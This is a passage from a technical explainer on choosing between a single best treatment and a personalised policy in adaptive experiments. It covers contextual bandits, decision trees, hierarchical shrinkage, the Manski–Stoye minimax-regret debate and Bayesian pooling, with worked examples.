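For d = 10 and η = 0.01, the experimenter tries 49 arms, regardless of the total number, and accepts a loss of up to 0.11, eleven times the error in the model. The factor √d appears because estimating the weights from a few arms and extrapolating to the rest can magnify the errors.

Guaranteeing a smaller loss can take a very large number of trials. With 500 features and enough arms, Lattimore and colleagues' lower bound implies that finding an arm within 2η of the best can take about three million trials, even without noise. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) reports that, in the general case, the best error achieved with a manageable sample size is still of order η√d. These results concern finding one best arm, so the structured search for a single product in the shop example has the same weakness as the search for a policy.

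An inaccurate model still leads to the right choice if it ranks the arms correctly. If the effect in the middle age band had been 0.3, the fitted line would still have been wrong, but it would have been positive in every band, so the policy would have been right. *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2023) derives conditions under which standard methods learn to choose well even though the linear model is wrong. This may be why the planned designs did well on the Yahoo and warfarin data, where the researchers did not expect outcomes to be linear.

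### Shallow decision trees

The experimenter can restrict the policies instead of assuming anything about outcomes. A *decision tree* is a policy that assigns an arm based on a person's answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are over 50. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions anyone has to answer.

Suppose there are four arms and ten characteristics with ten possible values each, which makes ten billion contexts. Each characteristic allows nine cut-offs, so there are 90 possible questions. The next table lists the number of trees and the result of the earlier union-bound formula, 4K·log(|Π|/δ)/ε², with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

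| Policy class | Number of policies, at most | Participants | Multiple of one arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm for everyone | 4 | 7,000 | 1 |
| Trees of depth 1 | 1,440 | 16,400 | 2.3 |
| Trees of depth 2 | 190 million | 35,300 | 5 |
| Trees of depth 3 | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 72,900 | 10 |
| Any mapping | 4 to the power of 10 billion | 22 trillion | 3 billion |

Each further level of the tree roughly doubles the sample needed, because it doubles the number of questions and final groups. Measures of richness such as the Natarajan dimension lead to a similar conclusion for continuous characteristics. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2017) allows the depth to grow with the sample size n if it stays below a fixed fraction of log₂(n). With 10,000 participants and a fraction of one half, the tree can have six levels, although regret then shrinks more slowly than for a fixed depth. An experimenter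 can also use the data to choose the depth, by penalising richer policy classes.

*Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* (2018) proves that the chosen tree's regret relative to the best tree of the same depth shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, without any assumption about the shape of the outcomes. In the example with three age bands, trees of depth 1 include the policy that gives everyone arm 1, so with enough data the experimenter would choose that policy.

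The benchmark can still be poor. Suppose arm 1 is better than arm 2 by 0.4 for young women and old men but worse by 0.4 for young men and old women, and all four groups are equally common. Splitting by age alone or by sex alone shows no difference between the arms, so a tree of depth 1 gains nothing over a single arm, while a tree of depth 2 gains 0.20. A linear model with age and sex as features but no interaction between them also gains nothing, because it predicts no difference between the arms for anyone.

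If the similarity assumption is wrong, an experimenter who chooses a policy from a class of trees loses some of the gain from personalisation, but with enough data the policy is still at least about as good as the best single arm. If the experimenter instead chooses arms by the predictions of a wrong outcome model, the policy can be worse than the best single arm even with a lot of data.

It is safer to use the model only to reduce noise, as Cho and Kallus do for a single arm. *Offline Multi-Action Policy Learning* corrects predicted outcomes in the same way to estimate a policy's value, so in a randomised experiment a bad prediction adds noise but no bias.

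The same correction helps if the experimenter has already used a wrong model to assign participants. Zhan, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, point out that such a model can lead methods like Thompson sampling to assign few people to good arms. In their tests, they still learned a nearly optimal tree from the resulting data. Their guarantee requires every arm to have some chance of being assigned in every context.

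### Pulling group estimates towards a common mean

A *hierarchical model* leaves the experimenter free to choose any arm in any group, but assumes that the groups' effects scatter around a common mean. Suppose they do so with variance τ², and that a group's own data gives an estimate with error variance s². The model combines the two as

w · (the group's own estimate) + (1 − w) · (the common mean), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

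Some models pull each group's estimate toward the mean, strongly when the group has little data and only slightly when it has a lot. A field experiment in Jordan, covered later, used a model of this kind.

In an example with fifty equally common groups and two arms, the effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1. With unit noise and 2,000 participants, each group has 40, so s² = 4/40 = 0.1 and w is only 0.09. With 20,000 participants, w rises to 0.5. The table gives the expected improvement over giving everyone arm 2, assuming the experimenter knows the mean and variance of the effects.

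| | 2,000 participants | 20,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher average in each group separately | 0.040 | 0.058 |
| Hierarchical model | 0.051 | 0.060 |
| Best single arm | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Best policy | 0.070 | 0.070 |

With 2,000 participants, choosing separately in each group is worse than giving everyone arm 1. The hierarchical model avoids this loss, and choosing separately would take about 7,800 participants to do as well. But the model hardly improves on giving everyone arm 1, because it chooses arm 2 only in a group where arm 2 leads by more than 0.5 in that group's own data. Pooling prevents most of the harm from noisy estimates here, but getting much of the gain from personalisation still takes far more data.

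The assumption fails if one group is very different from the others. Suppose arm 1 does worse than arm 2 by 0.4 in one group, and the estimate from that group's data alone is exactly −0.4. With 2,000 participants, the model's combined estimate is +0.01, so it recommends the wrong arm. With 20,000, the combined estimate is −0.175 and the recommendation is right. Unlike the error of a wrong linear model, this error disappears as more data from the group comes in. It lasts longest in rare groups, where the experimenter also has the least evidence that the group is an exception.

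## How the target changes the way participants should be assigned

To find out whether a group is an exception, an experimenter has to give some of its members a treatment that seems worse for them. A design that avoids such assignments still finds a single best treatment quickly. But learning a policy may require them in every context, so protecting participants can make the experiment much longer.

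### Dropping bad arms serves both goals

In the earlier example with four arms and gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, successive elimination takes about 215 participants instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It also reduces their cumulative regret from 100 · (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5) = 90 to about 15. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that successive elimination improves on the worst-case rates for both simple and cumulative regret when the gaps are large.

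Some conflict remains, because the experimenter has to keep trying the second-best arm to confirm that it is not the best. The formula for the characteristic time gives the size of this conflict for two equally noisy arms and a very small δ. If a share β of participants receives the better arm, the experiment needs 1/(4β(1 − β)) times as many participants as an equal split, and its cumulative regret is 1/β times the lowest possible.

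With two arms, the equal split that makes the experiment shortest therefore has twice the lowest possible cumulative regret. Raising β to 70% reduces this to 1.4 times the minimum and makes the experiment only 19% longer. At 99%, the regret is within 1% of the minimum, but the experiment takes 25 times as long as with an equal split.

### Why policies are different

To estimate a policy's value precisely, the experimenter must frequently assign the arm the policy would choose, in every part of the population. Krishnamurthy and colleagues measure how well a design does this by averaging 1/p over the population, where p is the probability that a participant receives the arm the best policy would choose. The variance of the estimated value grows with this average. With four arms and equal assignment, p is always 1/4, so the average is 4.

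Suppose an adaptive design gives the right arm to 95% of the population with probability 0.9. In the other 5%, early results were misleading, and the probability is only 0.01. The average of 1/p is then

0.95/0.9 + 0.05/0.01 ≈ 6.1.

About 86% of participants receive the right arm, compared with 25% under equal assignment, yet the bound on the variance is 50% higher. The experimenter doesn't know which 5% of people are being treated wrongly, and has to keep trying arms that look inferior in many contexts to find them. In most of those contexts, the arms really are inferior.

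### An example with many contexts and few policies

Li and colleagues constructed a problem in which this conflict is severe. There are m equally common contexts, two arms and only m policies. Policy i gives arm 1 in context i and arm 2 in every other context. Policy 1 picks the better arm in every context. The better arm has a mean of Δ, the other has a mean of zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

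Policy 1 differs from any other policy in two contexts, so its value is only 2Δ/m higher. The difficulty measure ρ, defined earlier, is of order m/Δ². Li and colleagues' method therefore finds the best policy with about (m/Δ²) · log m participants, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

A design with the best worst-case guarantee on cumulative regret needs many more participants. For two arms and m policies, it guarantees that regret is at most about √(2T log m) after T participants. This guarantee limits what the experimenter can learn.

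1. Each trial of the wrong arm costs Δ, so the guarantee allows at most √(2T log m)/Δ such trials.
2. The experimenter has to divide these trials among about m contexts, so some context gets at most √(2T log m)/(mΔ) of them.
3. If arm 1 had a mean slightly above 2Δ in that context instead of zero, a different policy would be best. Ruling this out takes a number of trials of arm 1 there proportional to 1/Δ².
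4. The number of trials in step 2 must be at least this large, so T must be at least of order m²/(Δ² log m).

The table gives the two rates for Δ = 1, ignoring constants.

| Contexts | Best design for finding the policy: m log m | Design with the lowest worst-case cumulative regret: m²/log m |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23 | 43 |
| 100 | 460 | 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 6,900 | 145,000 |
| 10,000 | 92,000 | 10.9 million |

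With ten contexts, the difference is small enough that the omitted constants could offset it. With 1,000 contexts, the low-regret design needs about 21 times as many participants. But if the faster experiment assigns both arms equally, its 6,900 participants lose about 3,450 units of outcome in total, while the low-regret guarantee would allow a loss of only about 310.

The conflict arises because the policy class is small, and the number of contexts alone would not cause it. A small class lowers the cumulative regret that a design can guarantee, but designs that achieve this lower regret cannot try the inferior arm often enough in every context. If the class contained all 2ᵐ mappings, the best worst-case guarantee would be about √(2Tm), which allows enough trials in every context. Step 4 would then require only about m/Δ² participants, which every design needs anyway, and the experimenter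 could do well on both kinds of regret by running successive elimination separately in each context.

The example also depends on exact identification. No policy in the class loses more than 2Δ/m, which is 0.002 for 1,000 contexts and Δ = 1. An experimenter who tolerates that loss can pick any of the policies without collecting data.

### The conflict without exact identification

Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that a similar conflict exists for simple regret. In their hard problems, one arm usually succeeds 75% of the time and the others 50% of the time. There are many rare contexts, and in a few of them one of the other arms may succeed every time. The experimenter doesn't know which contexts or which arm.

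Missing an exception matters only if the exception is common enough to push simple regret above the target. If the experimenter halves the target, exceptions half as common start to matter, and the experimenter has twice as many contexts to search. Each context requires trying every other arm a certain number of times, and most of these trials lower the chance of success by 25 percentage points. For a fixed number of participants, halving simple regret therefore doubles cumulative regret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved more generally that if a design's simple regret is √ω times smaller than the worst-case rate on such problems, its cumulative regret must be about √ω times larger than the worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

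They also gave a method, *Risk Adjusted Proportional Response*, that lets the experimenter choose ω between 1 and the number of arms, K.

1. Run the experiment in stages, each twice as long as the one before. After each stage, fit a model that predicts every arm's outcome from the context.
2. For each context, list the plausible arms, meaning those with predictions close enough to the best one. The margin depends on the risk of leaving out the right arm. At a risk of 5%, the lists contain the best policy's arm for at least 95% of the population, with high probability. A lower risk requires longer lists.
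3. For each participant, draw a risk level at random and assign one of the arms on the corresponding list with equal probability. About half of the participants get an arm from the shortest list, and the rest from lists that may be longer.
4. Before the next stage, adjust the range of risk levels within the limit set by ω. A larger ω allows lower risks, so more participants receive arms that look inferior.
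5. Compare the model's estimates of policy values with estimates that don't rely on the model. If they disagree too much, stop updating the assignment rule, since the model is probably wrong.

With ω = 1, the method has nearly the best worst-case bound on cumulative regret. A larger ω can lower the bound on simple regret by a factor of up to √ω, but it can raise the bound on cumulative regret by up to the same factor. With 16 arms, ω = 4 can halve the bound on simple regret and double the bound on cumulative regret, while ω = 16 can change each by a factor of four. With two arms, the factor is at most about 1.4.

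For a fixed target, a larger ω mainly concentrates the same total loss on fewer participants. Simple regret falls with the square root of the sample size, so an experimenter with ω = 4 can reach the target with a quarter of the participants needed with ω = 1. The guarantee on total loss is the same in both experiments, so each participant in the smaller one can lose up to four times as much on average.

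The full improvement requires a correct outcome model, a clear best arm in every context and a large experiment. If the best arm beats the others by at least Δ in every context, the bounds imply that the full improvement is reached only when the worst-case guarantee on simple regret is below about Δ/ω^1.5, ignoring constants. This threshold is Δ/8 for ω = 4 and Δ/64 for ω = 16. An experimenter who would accept simple regret of Δ/10 therefore has little reason to choose a large ω.

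Near-ties limit the improvement too. If there are 16 arms and two of them are close to the best in 95% of the population, the guarantee on simple regret can improve by a factor of at most about 2.4, instead of four.

### Practical rules for one arm

Most experimenters use simpler rules, which differ in how quickly they stop assigning participants to arms that are behind. With Thompson sampling, once an arm is 99% likely to be the best, only one participant in a hundred is assigned to any other arm, so the evidence to confirm the choice accumulates slowly.

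*Top-two sampling* fixes this with a small change to Thompson sampling. The experimenter draws a leading arm as usual, then redraws until a different arm comes up, which becomes the challenger. The participant receives the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. With β = 1, the rule is ordinary Thompson sampling.

The experiment with recruitment strategies in India used Kasy and Sautmann's *exploration sampling*. This method gives each arm a share of the next wave proportional to pₐ(1 − pₐ), where pₐ is the current probability that arm a is the best. The factor 1 − pₐ reduces the share of an arm that is almost certainly the best, because more data on that arm alone would hardly change the decision.

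The table compares the rules for three arms when the probabilities of being the best are 90%, 8% and 2%.

| Rule | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform assignment | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Thompson sampling | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Top-two sampling, β = 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Exploration sampling | 49% | 40% | 11% |

As the experimenter becomes more certain, exploration sampling assigns nearly half of the participants to the leading arm and divides the rest among the most plausible alternatives. Half is the ideal share when there are two equally noisy arms, but it can be too high when many arms are close behind the best one. If nine arms all trail the best one by the same amount, the ideal share for the best arm is 25%, and assigning it half means the experiment needs a quarter more participants.

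In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) simulated the choice among six arms with means of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and stopped each experiment once the best arm was clear. They compared top-two sampling with a rule that usually assigns the current best arm but sometimes picks any arm at random. In one comparison, both rules gave the best arm to roughly 65% of participants. The experiment took about 4,700 participants with top-two sampling and 13,000 with the other rule, which assigned clearly inferior arms as often as arms close to the best.

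The theory explains why one tuning parameter is enough for choosing a single arm. As the population grows very large, the experimenter should divide the trials of inferior arms so that the evidence against each one grows equally fast. Only the best arm's share depends on how much the experimenter cares about participants compared with finishing early. In the simulations, setting β below 1 greatly shortened the experiment but had a negligible effect on total regret, which included the 100 million people in the target population.

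These results assume that the experimenter can stop whenever the evidence is strong enough. Many field experiments instead have a fixed budget, and Qin and Russo note that there is still no equally precise theory for that case.

### The same rules when the target is a policy

A rule designed for choosing one arm can collect too little of the data that a policy needs. Suppose one of six arms is the worst on average but the best for a tenth of the population. In Qin and Russo's simulation, the worst arm received about 1.8% of the participants. At that rate, an experiment with 5,000 participants would give this arm to only about nine people from that tenth. If the noise in outcomes has a standard deviation of 1, their average outcome would have a standard error of 0.33. Uniform assignment would give the arm to about 83 of them, reducing the standard error to 0.11.

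When the goal is to choose one best treatment, neglecting this arm is right because it has no chance of being best for the whole population. Someone learning a policy needs the arm only for the minority group, but can find that out only by trying it in the other groups too.

The experimenter can instead apply Thompson sampling or top-two sampling within each context, usually with a shared outcome model. This keeps an arm in use in every context where it could still be the best. But each context has much less data than the whole experiment, so unlucky early results are more likely to stop the best arm from being assigned unless every arm keeps a minimum assignment probability.

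Uniform assignment is hard to beat when the target is a policy. It keeps every comparison possible, it doesn't rely on a model, and its worst-case rate, as shown earlier, is nearly the best possible. In simulations based on a field experiment, described later, it led to better policies than standard bandit methods did. Its weakness is that participants receive poor arms as often at the end of the experiment as at the start.

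### Starting with one arm and adding contexts later

Experimenters often don't know whether contexts matter. Ignoring them reduces the data needed but forgoes any gain from personalisation. *OSOM* (Chatterji, Muthukumar and Bartlett, 2019) describes a case from news recommendation in which complex models earned more clicks than simple ones over a whole day, but not over half a day. This suggests starting with constant policies and adding contexts once there is enough data.

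Their method does this with a running test.

1. Assign arms by their plausible average outcomes, ignoring contexts.
2. In the background, fit a linear model with d context features. For each participant, record an optimistic prediction of the outcome under the arm that this model would have chosen.
3. Compare the sum of these predictions with the sum of the outcomes so far.
4. If the predictions are ahead by more than a threshold of about (√d + √K)·√t after t participants, use the linear model for the rest of the experiment.

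The threshold is about as large as the cumulative regret from learning the linear model. If contexts don't matter, the method almost never switches, and its regret grows at the same logarithmic rate as for a method built for one best arm. If they do matter, its regret is close to the best worst-case rate for the linear model. This guarantee requires contexts that are random and vary enough in every direction.

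The test can miss a worthwhile personalisation gain. With 100 features, 10 arms and 10,000 participants, the threshold is about 1,300 units of outcome, or 0.13 per participant, ignoring constants and logarithms. A smaller gain may never trigger the switch. That is reasonable when the goal is to protect participants, because learning the linear model could worsen their outcomes by more than using it would improve them. But if the experimenter then recommends a policy for millions of people, a gain of 0.05 per person may be worth finding.

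*Model selection for contextual bandits* (Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo, 2019) extends this idea to a sequence of linear policy classes with more and more features. The experimenter doesn't need to know how many features, d, the best policy uses. With T participants, the bound on cumulative regret is about T^(2/3)·d^(1/3), compared with √(Td) when d is known. For a million participants and ten features, these bounds are about 21,500 and 3,200, so not knowing d raises the bound nearly sevenfold.

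The method works because estimating how much a richer linear class would improve outcomes takes less data than learning the best policy in that class. An estimate of the features' total effect can be accurate even when the estimate of each weight is poor, because many of the errors cancel. *Estimating Optimal Policy Value in General Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) improved the rates further by estimating the value of the best policy directly. An experimenter could use the same idea in a pilot study to decide whether to aim for a policy before collecting the data to learn one.

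### When switching has a price

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, showed that an experimenter who starts with a small policy class and moves to a larger one if necessary can't, in general, do as well as someone who knew the right class from the start.

Suppose the small class contains one constant policy and the large class Π has log|Π| = 100. An experimenter who knew which class to use could have a cumulative regret of about √T with the small class, or 10√T with the large one, ignoring constants. Marinov and Zimmert proved that if the regret relative to the constant policy is at most C√T, then in the worst case the regret relative to the large class is at least about

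max(C, 100/C) · √T.

With C = 1, the constant policy is fully protected, but the regret relative to the large class can reach 100√T instead of 10√T. With 10,000 participants, that is 10,000 units, or one per participant. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, regret can't be larger than that, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Choosing C = 10 gives the ideal rate for the large class but raises the regret relative to the constant policy to 10√T. They also gave a method that achieves every such compromise, up to a factor that depends on the number of arms and classes.

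The proof uses three arms. Arm 3 has a known outcome slightly better than the average of arms 1 and 2, and assigning it gives no information about them. The other policies choose between arms 1 and 2. Either all of these policies do no better than a coin toss, or exactly one of them does better and also beats arm 3. To find out which is true, the experimenter has to assign arms 1 and 2, and each of those trials lowers the expected outcome if arm 3 is the best.

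In this problem, detecting that some policy beats the constant one takes about as much data as finding that policy. With linear classes, the experimenter can often detect the improvement before finding the policy, which is why Foster and colleagues' method works. *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021) describes conditions under which not knowing the class has a negligible effect on performance, such as when a sequence of linear models contains a correct one and the features vary enough.

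Marinov and Zimmert proved the exact trade-off for random contexts only for designs that choose a policy before the participant's context is revealed. For designs that can use the context when choosing the policy, their result is weaker but still rules out the general guarantee theorists had hoped for.

The difficulty comes from protecting participants while the right policy class is unknown. An experimenter who cares only about simple regret can assign participants uniformly across all arms and choose among the classes afterwards, much like choosing the depth of a decision tree. The assignment then doesn't have to favour either target in advance.

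## When a single arm is the better target

An experimenter who has assigned all arms with equal probability still has to decide whether to recommend one arm or a policy. A policy can use differences between groups, but one learned from a limited sample also gives some groups the wrong arm. If the losses from those mistakes exceed what personalisation could gain, people do better when everyone gets the same arm, even if the best arm differs between groups.

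### The break-even sample size

Let G be the personalisation gain. An experimenter who recommends a single arm loses at least G relative to the best policy in the class, and more if they pick the wrong arm. One who recommends a policy loses only through estimation errors, but these are larger. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2016), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, call the loss from restricting the class *approximation error* and the loss from limited data *estimation error*. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds on regret that both have these two parts. The approximation error does not shrink as the sample grows, and it depends on how much effects vary with characteristics that the policy ignores.

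For K arms and T participants, the earlier worst-case bounds put the estimation error at about κ√(MK/T). Here M is the Natarajan dimension of the policy class (1 for constant policies), and κ is a constant that depends on the noise and the method. The total loss is then roughly G + κ√(K/T) for a single arm and κ√(MK/T) for a policy. The policy loses less when

T > κ²K(√M − 1)² / G².

With four arms, M = 16, a personalisation gain of 0.05 and κ = 0.5, the break-even point is 0.25 · 4 · 9 / 0.0025 = 3,600 participants. At that size, the single arm and the policy each lose about 0.067. With 900 participants, the single arm loses 0.083 and the policy loses 0.133. With 14,400, the policy loses 0.033 and the single arm loses 0.058, mostly because it forgoes the personalisation gain.

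Halving the gain to 0.025 would raise the break-even point from 3,600 participants to 14,400. The constant κ matters just as much and is hard to know. The earlier direct calculation for two arms with unit noise corresponds to κ ≈ 0.24, which would lower the break-even point from 3,600 to about 830.

Because the formula compares two bounds, it is only a rough guide to any one experiment. Each bound describes the effects that are hardest for that option, and real effects are usually easier. In the earlier example where arm 1 leads by 0.3 in nine of ten groups and trails by 0.1 in the tenth, the gain from a policy is 0.01. The formula with κ = 0.24 puts the break-even point at about 5,400 participants, but a direct calculation of the expected losses puts it at about 1,640. In the example with effects of 0.5 and −0.4 in two equal groups, choosing the arm with the higher average in each group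 beats a single arm with only four participants, one for each pairing of arm and group. The expected loss is 0.17 for the policy and 0.22 for the single arm. A policy can therefore have the lower expected loss long before the experimenter is sure it is right, which in this example took about 160 participants at the 95% level.

The formula can also put the break-even point too low. If one arm is clearly best on average, the experimenter almost always picks it, so the single arm loses only G. If the policy's estimation error is still near its bound, the break-even point in the main example rises to κ²KM/G² = 6,400.

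Experimenters rarely know G in advance, so they have to guess it from earlier studies or a pilot. The economists Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye studied what to do without such a guess.

### Manski's case for using contexts in small samples

Both judge a rule by *minimax regret*, which means preferring the rule with the smallest expected regret under the effects that are worst for it. The experimenter doesn't have to say how likely different effects are. In *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, Manski (2004) used this criterion to ask how large a sample must be before using more contexts is certain to help. For two arms and outcomes between 0 and 1, the argument goes as follows.

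1. Suppose n participants in each group receive each arm, and the experimenter picks the arm with the higher average in each group. If the arms differ by δ in some group, the probability of picking the worse one is at most exp(−nδ²).
2. The expected loss in that group is therefore at most δ·exp(−nδ²). This is largest at δ = 1/√(2n), where it equals 0.43/√n.
3. A rule that ignores the groups can lose much more. If arm 1 always succeeds in one half of the population and always fails in the other, and arm 2 does the reverse, any single arm loses 0.5 compared with the best policy, however much data there is.
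4. Using the groups is certain to have the smaller worst-case regret once 0.43/√n is below 0.5, which is already true for n = 1.

This gives the earlier figure of 100 participants for fifty equally common groups. If the population has two groups and one makes up only 10% of it, giving everyone the same arm loses at most 0.1. The condition then requires 19 participants per arm in each group, or 76 in total. If the smaller group makes up only 1%, the total rises to about 7,400.

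In the working paper of the same title, Manski (2003) concluded that the prevailing use of contexts was "too conservative", meaning researchers pooled different groups too readily.

The sample sizes are small because the worst case for a single arm is extreme: a drug that cures every patient in one half of the population and none in the other. Few experimenters would expect that. Suppose instead that each arm's success rate can differ by at most ten percentage points between groups. Ignoring fifty equal groups then lowers the success rate by at most five percentage points, and the same calculation shows that 7,400 participants, rather than 100, would be enough to justify using the groups. Fewer may also be enough, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Still, the conclusion that researchers pool too much depends heavily on allowing effects of any size and sign in every group.

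### Stoye's objection

Manski compared bounds on the regret of particular rules. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, derived the exact rule that minimizes worst-case regret. If nothing limits how effects differ between groups, that rule chooses each group's arm using only that group's outcomes, whatever the sample size.

Stoye's proof treats the problem as a game against an opponent who chooses the true effects to make regret as large as possible. Since nothing links the groups, the opponent's best strategy is to draw each group's effects independently. Outcomes in one group then carry no information about any other, so the experimenter's best reply is to choose each group's treatment using only that group's data.

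The resulting recommendations are strange. Suppose the outcome is success or failure and a coin toss assigns each participant to an arm. If a group's only participant receives arm 2 and fails, the rule gives arm 1 to everyone in that group, even if arm 2 did far better in every other group. If a group has no participants, the rule tosses a coin to choose the arm, which leads to the coin-toss result for continuous contexts mentioned earlier.

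Manski quotes Stoye at length in his lecture slides, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*. Stoye says that medical researchers might well consider the effect of race on treatment outcomes, but would hardly ignore all experience with white patients when treating black patients unless samples were extremely large. Stoye calls Manski's result on small sample sizes "merely an approximation of a much stronger, and pathological, one", and concludes that it cannot support a criticism of how researchers pool data and instead raises doubts about minimax regret as a criterion.

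The two economists agree on the mathematics. Manski's slides on the topic end by asking what the result suggests about minimax regret and about methods that pool data without assuming that groups are similar. The second question matters because someone who uses white patients' outcomes to choose treatments for black patients must believe that the two groups respond somewhat alike. Without that belief, it is not strange to ignore the other group's data.

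### Limiting how much groups can differ

Stoye had suggested that the problem might lie in the missing assumption rather than the criterion. To test this, Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, kept minimax regret but assumed that each arm's success rate differs between groups by at most b. The result depends on two thresholds for b. If b is below the lower one, ignoring the contexts and giving everyone the arm with the higher overall success is a minimax-regret rule. If b is above the higher one, choosing separately for each group is minimax-regret again. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of participants.

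A normal approximation for two equally common groups and success rates near 50% helps to explain why the best rule ignores the groups completely even though they can differ. Even if the experimenter knew that the groups were identical, the worst-case regret from choosing the wrong arm would be about 0.17/√N, and no rule could reduce it. If the groups can differ, a single arm can also lose up to b/2 by treating them alike. But this loss is largest when the arms are equally good on average, and then choosing the wrong single arm adds no regret. The worst-case regret of a single arm is therefore the larger of the two losses, not their sum. As long as b/2 is below 0.17/√N, the possible difference between the groups does not raise the worst-case regret.

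The same approximation gives a value of b above which choosing separately for each group is optimal, because the opponent in Stoye's game can then choose the most damaging effects in each group independently. The next table gives the limits in percentage points.

| Participants | One arm is optimal if b is below | Separate choices are optimal if b is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 10.6 |
| 400 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
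| 1,600 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

An experimenter who thinks that success rates could differ by ten points between two groups should therefore treat the groups separately once the experiment has only about 110 participants. With fifty equally common groups, that threshold rises to about 2,800 under the approximation, because each group has a much smaller share of the data. Stoye's assumption justifies pooling only when the sample is small, there are many groups, or the groups respond very similarly.

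The weak point is b, because the data cannot prove that no group differs by more than a given amount. *Shrinkage*, which the hierarchical model described earlier also uses, is a compromise that depends less on choosing b correctly. *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice* (2022) proves that a shrinkage rule has a smaller worst-case regret than pooling if the limit on how much effects vary is at least 0.68 times the average standard error of the groups' estimates. With unit noise, two arms and 40 participants per group, the standard error is 0.32, so the limit must be at least 0.22. With 400 per group, it must be at least 0.07. A small error in the limit changes the guarantee only slightly.

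The use of worst-case regret is also open to doubt, because it is calculated before the experiment and so covers effects that the data may later make very unlikely. Opocher suggests recalculating the worst case after seeing some data and considering only the distributions that remain possible. This would combine minimax and Bayesian reasoning.

The other premise is that the experimenter should be compared with someone who can choose any mapping from contexts to arms. Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, calls this benchmark unreasonable for public policies, which are seldom allowed to be arbitrarily complex. An experimenter who considers only a simple class of policies, as Kitagawa and Tetenov do, accepts the approximation error as part of the task.

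### The Bayesian answer

A Bayesian experimenter starts with a probability distribution over the possible effects, updates it with the data, and gives each group the arm with the highest expected outcome. Let p_c be the share of group c, and let m(c, a) be the outcome that the experimenter expects from arm a in that group after seeing the data. Then

Σ_c p_c · max over a of m(c, a) ≥ max over a of Σ_c p_c · m(c, a).

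The left side is the expected value of choosing an arm in each group, and the right side is the expected value of the best single arm. Suppose the experimenter expects arm 1 to beat arm 2 by 0.3 in one half of the population and to lose by 0.1 in the other. Compared with giving everyone arm 2, choosing separately adds 0.15 to the average outcome, while a single arm adds at most 0.10. Using context therefore never lowers the expected value if observing and using it takes no extra resources. A single arm does equally well only when the updated beliefs make it best or tied for best in every group.

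This seems to contradict the earlier finding that a personalised policy can be worse than a single arm, but the two results differ in how the experimenter uses the other groups' data. As Manski notes, a Bayesian can always choose the arm for each group separately, but can use everyone's outcomes to form the beliefs behind each choice. In the earlier example with fifty equal groups, the effects of arm 1 follow a normal distribution with mean 0.05 and standard deviation 0.1. The table shows what a Bayesian who knows this distribution would recommend.

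| Participants | Average number of groups given arm 2 | Chance that every group gets arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 2,000 | 2.4 | 8% |
| 20,000 | 12 | almost 0 |
| Unlimited | 15 | almost 0 |

With 500 participants, each group has ten, and a group's own data would have to favour arm 2 by more than 2.0 to outweigh the evidence from the other groups. The experimenter therefore nearly always recommends one arm for everyone, without deciding to beforehand. As the sample grows, the experimenter makes exceptions for groups where the evidence is strong enough.

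The guarantee holds under the experimenter's own beliefs, which can be wrong. A Bayesian who believes that the groups have nothing in common and that every effect is equally likely would choose the arm with the higher average in each group. As shown earlier, with 2,000 participants this does worse than giving everyone arm 1, so the loss from the mistaken belief is larger than the gain from using the contexts.

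In clinical trials, at least, the choice of prior beliefs need not be entirely arbitrary. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) describes a proposal to base the prior on the effect size and standard deviation that researchers assumed when they planned the trial. The paper recommends using shrinkage estimates for subgroups more routinely, because they are typically more realistic than separate estimates for each subgroup or one estimate for everybody.

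The Bayesian argument also doesn't show how large the advantage is. In the example with 2,000 participants, the hierarchical model beats the single arm by only 0.001, so even a small drawback to measuring the characteristic or running two treatments side by side would make the single arm the better choice.

### Letting the data choose the class

An experimenter who does not trust any prior can use the data to choose between a single arm and richer policies. Comparing their estimated values directly favours the richer policies because of overfitting. Tetenov gives an example from an experiment with 11,204 adult applicants to a US job-training programme. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, and the contexts were years of education and previous earnings. The estimates in the table are gains per applicant compared with offering training to nobody, before subtracting the cost of training.

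| Policy | Share offered training | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | $1,157 |
| One cut-off for each characteristic | 93% | $1,277 |
| Cut-off for a weighted sum of the two | 90% | $1,408 |
| Flexible estimate of the effect for each applicant | 82% | $1,867 |

The estimates rise as the policies become more flexible, which would happen even if training helped everyone equally. The 95% confidence interval for the weighted-sum policy runs from $592 to $2,225, so its estimated lead of $251 over training everyone is small compared with the uncertainty.

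Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan correct for this with a penalty. Their method, *penalised welfare maximisation*, works through a list of policy classes. In one example, the first class contains only "treat everyone" and "treat no one", the second uses a cut-off for one characteristic, and the third uses cut-offs for two.

1. In each class, find the policy with the highest estimated value.
2. Estimate how much this value overstates the policy's true value. This is the penalty.
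3. Subtract the penalty. If the list of classes is infinite, also subtract √(k/n) for the k-th class, where n is the number of participants.
4. Recommend the policy with the highest value after these subtractions.

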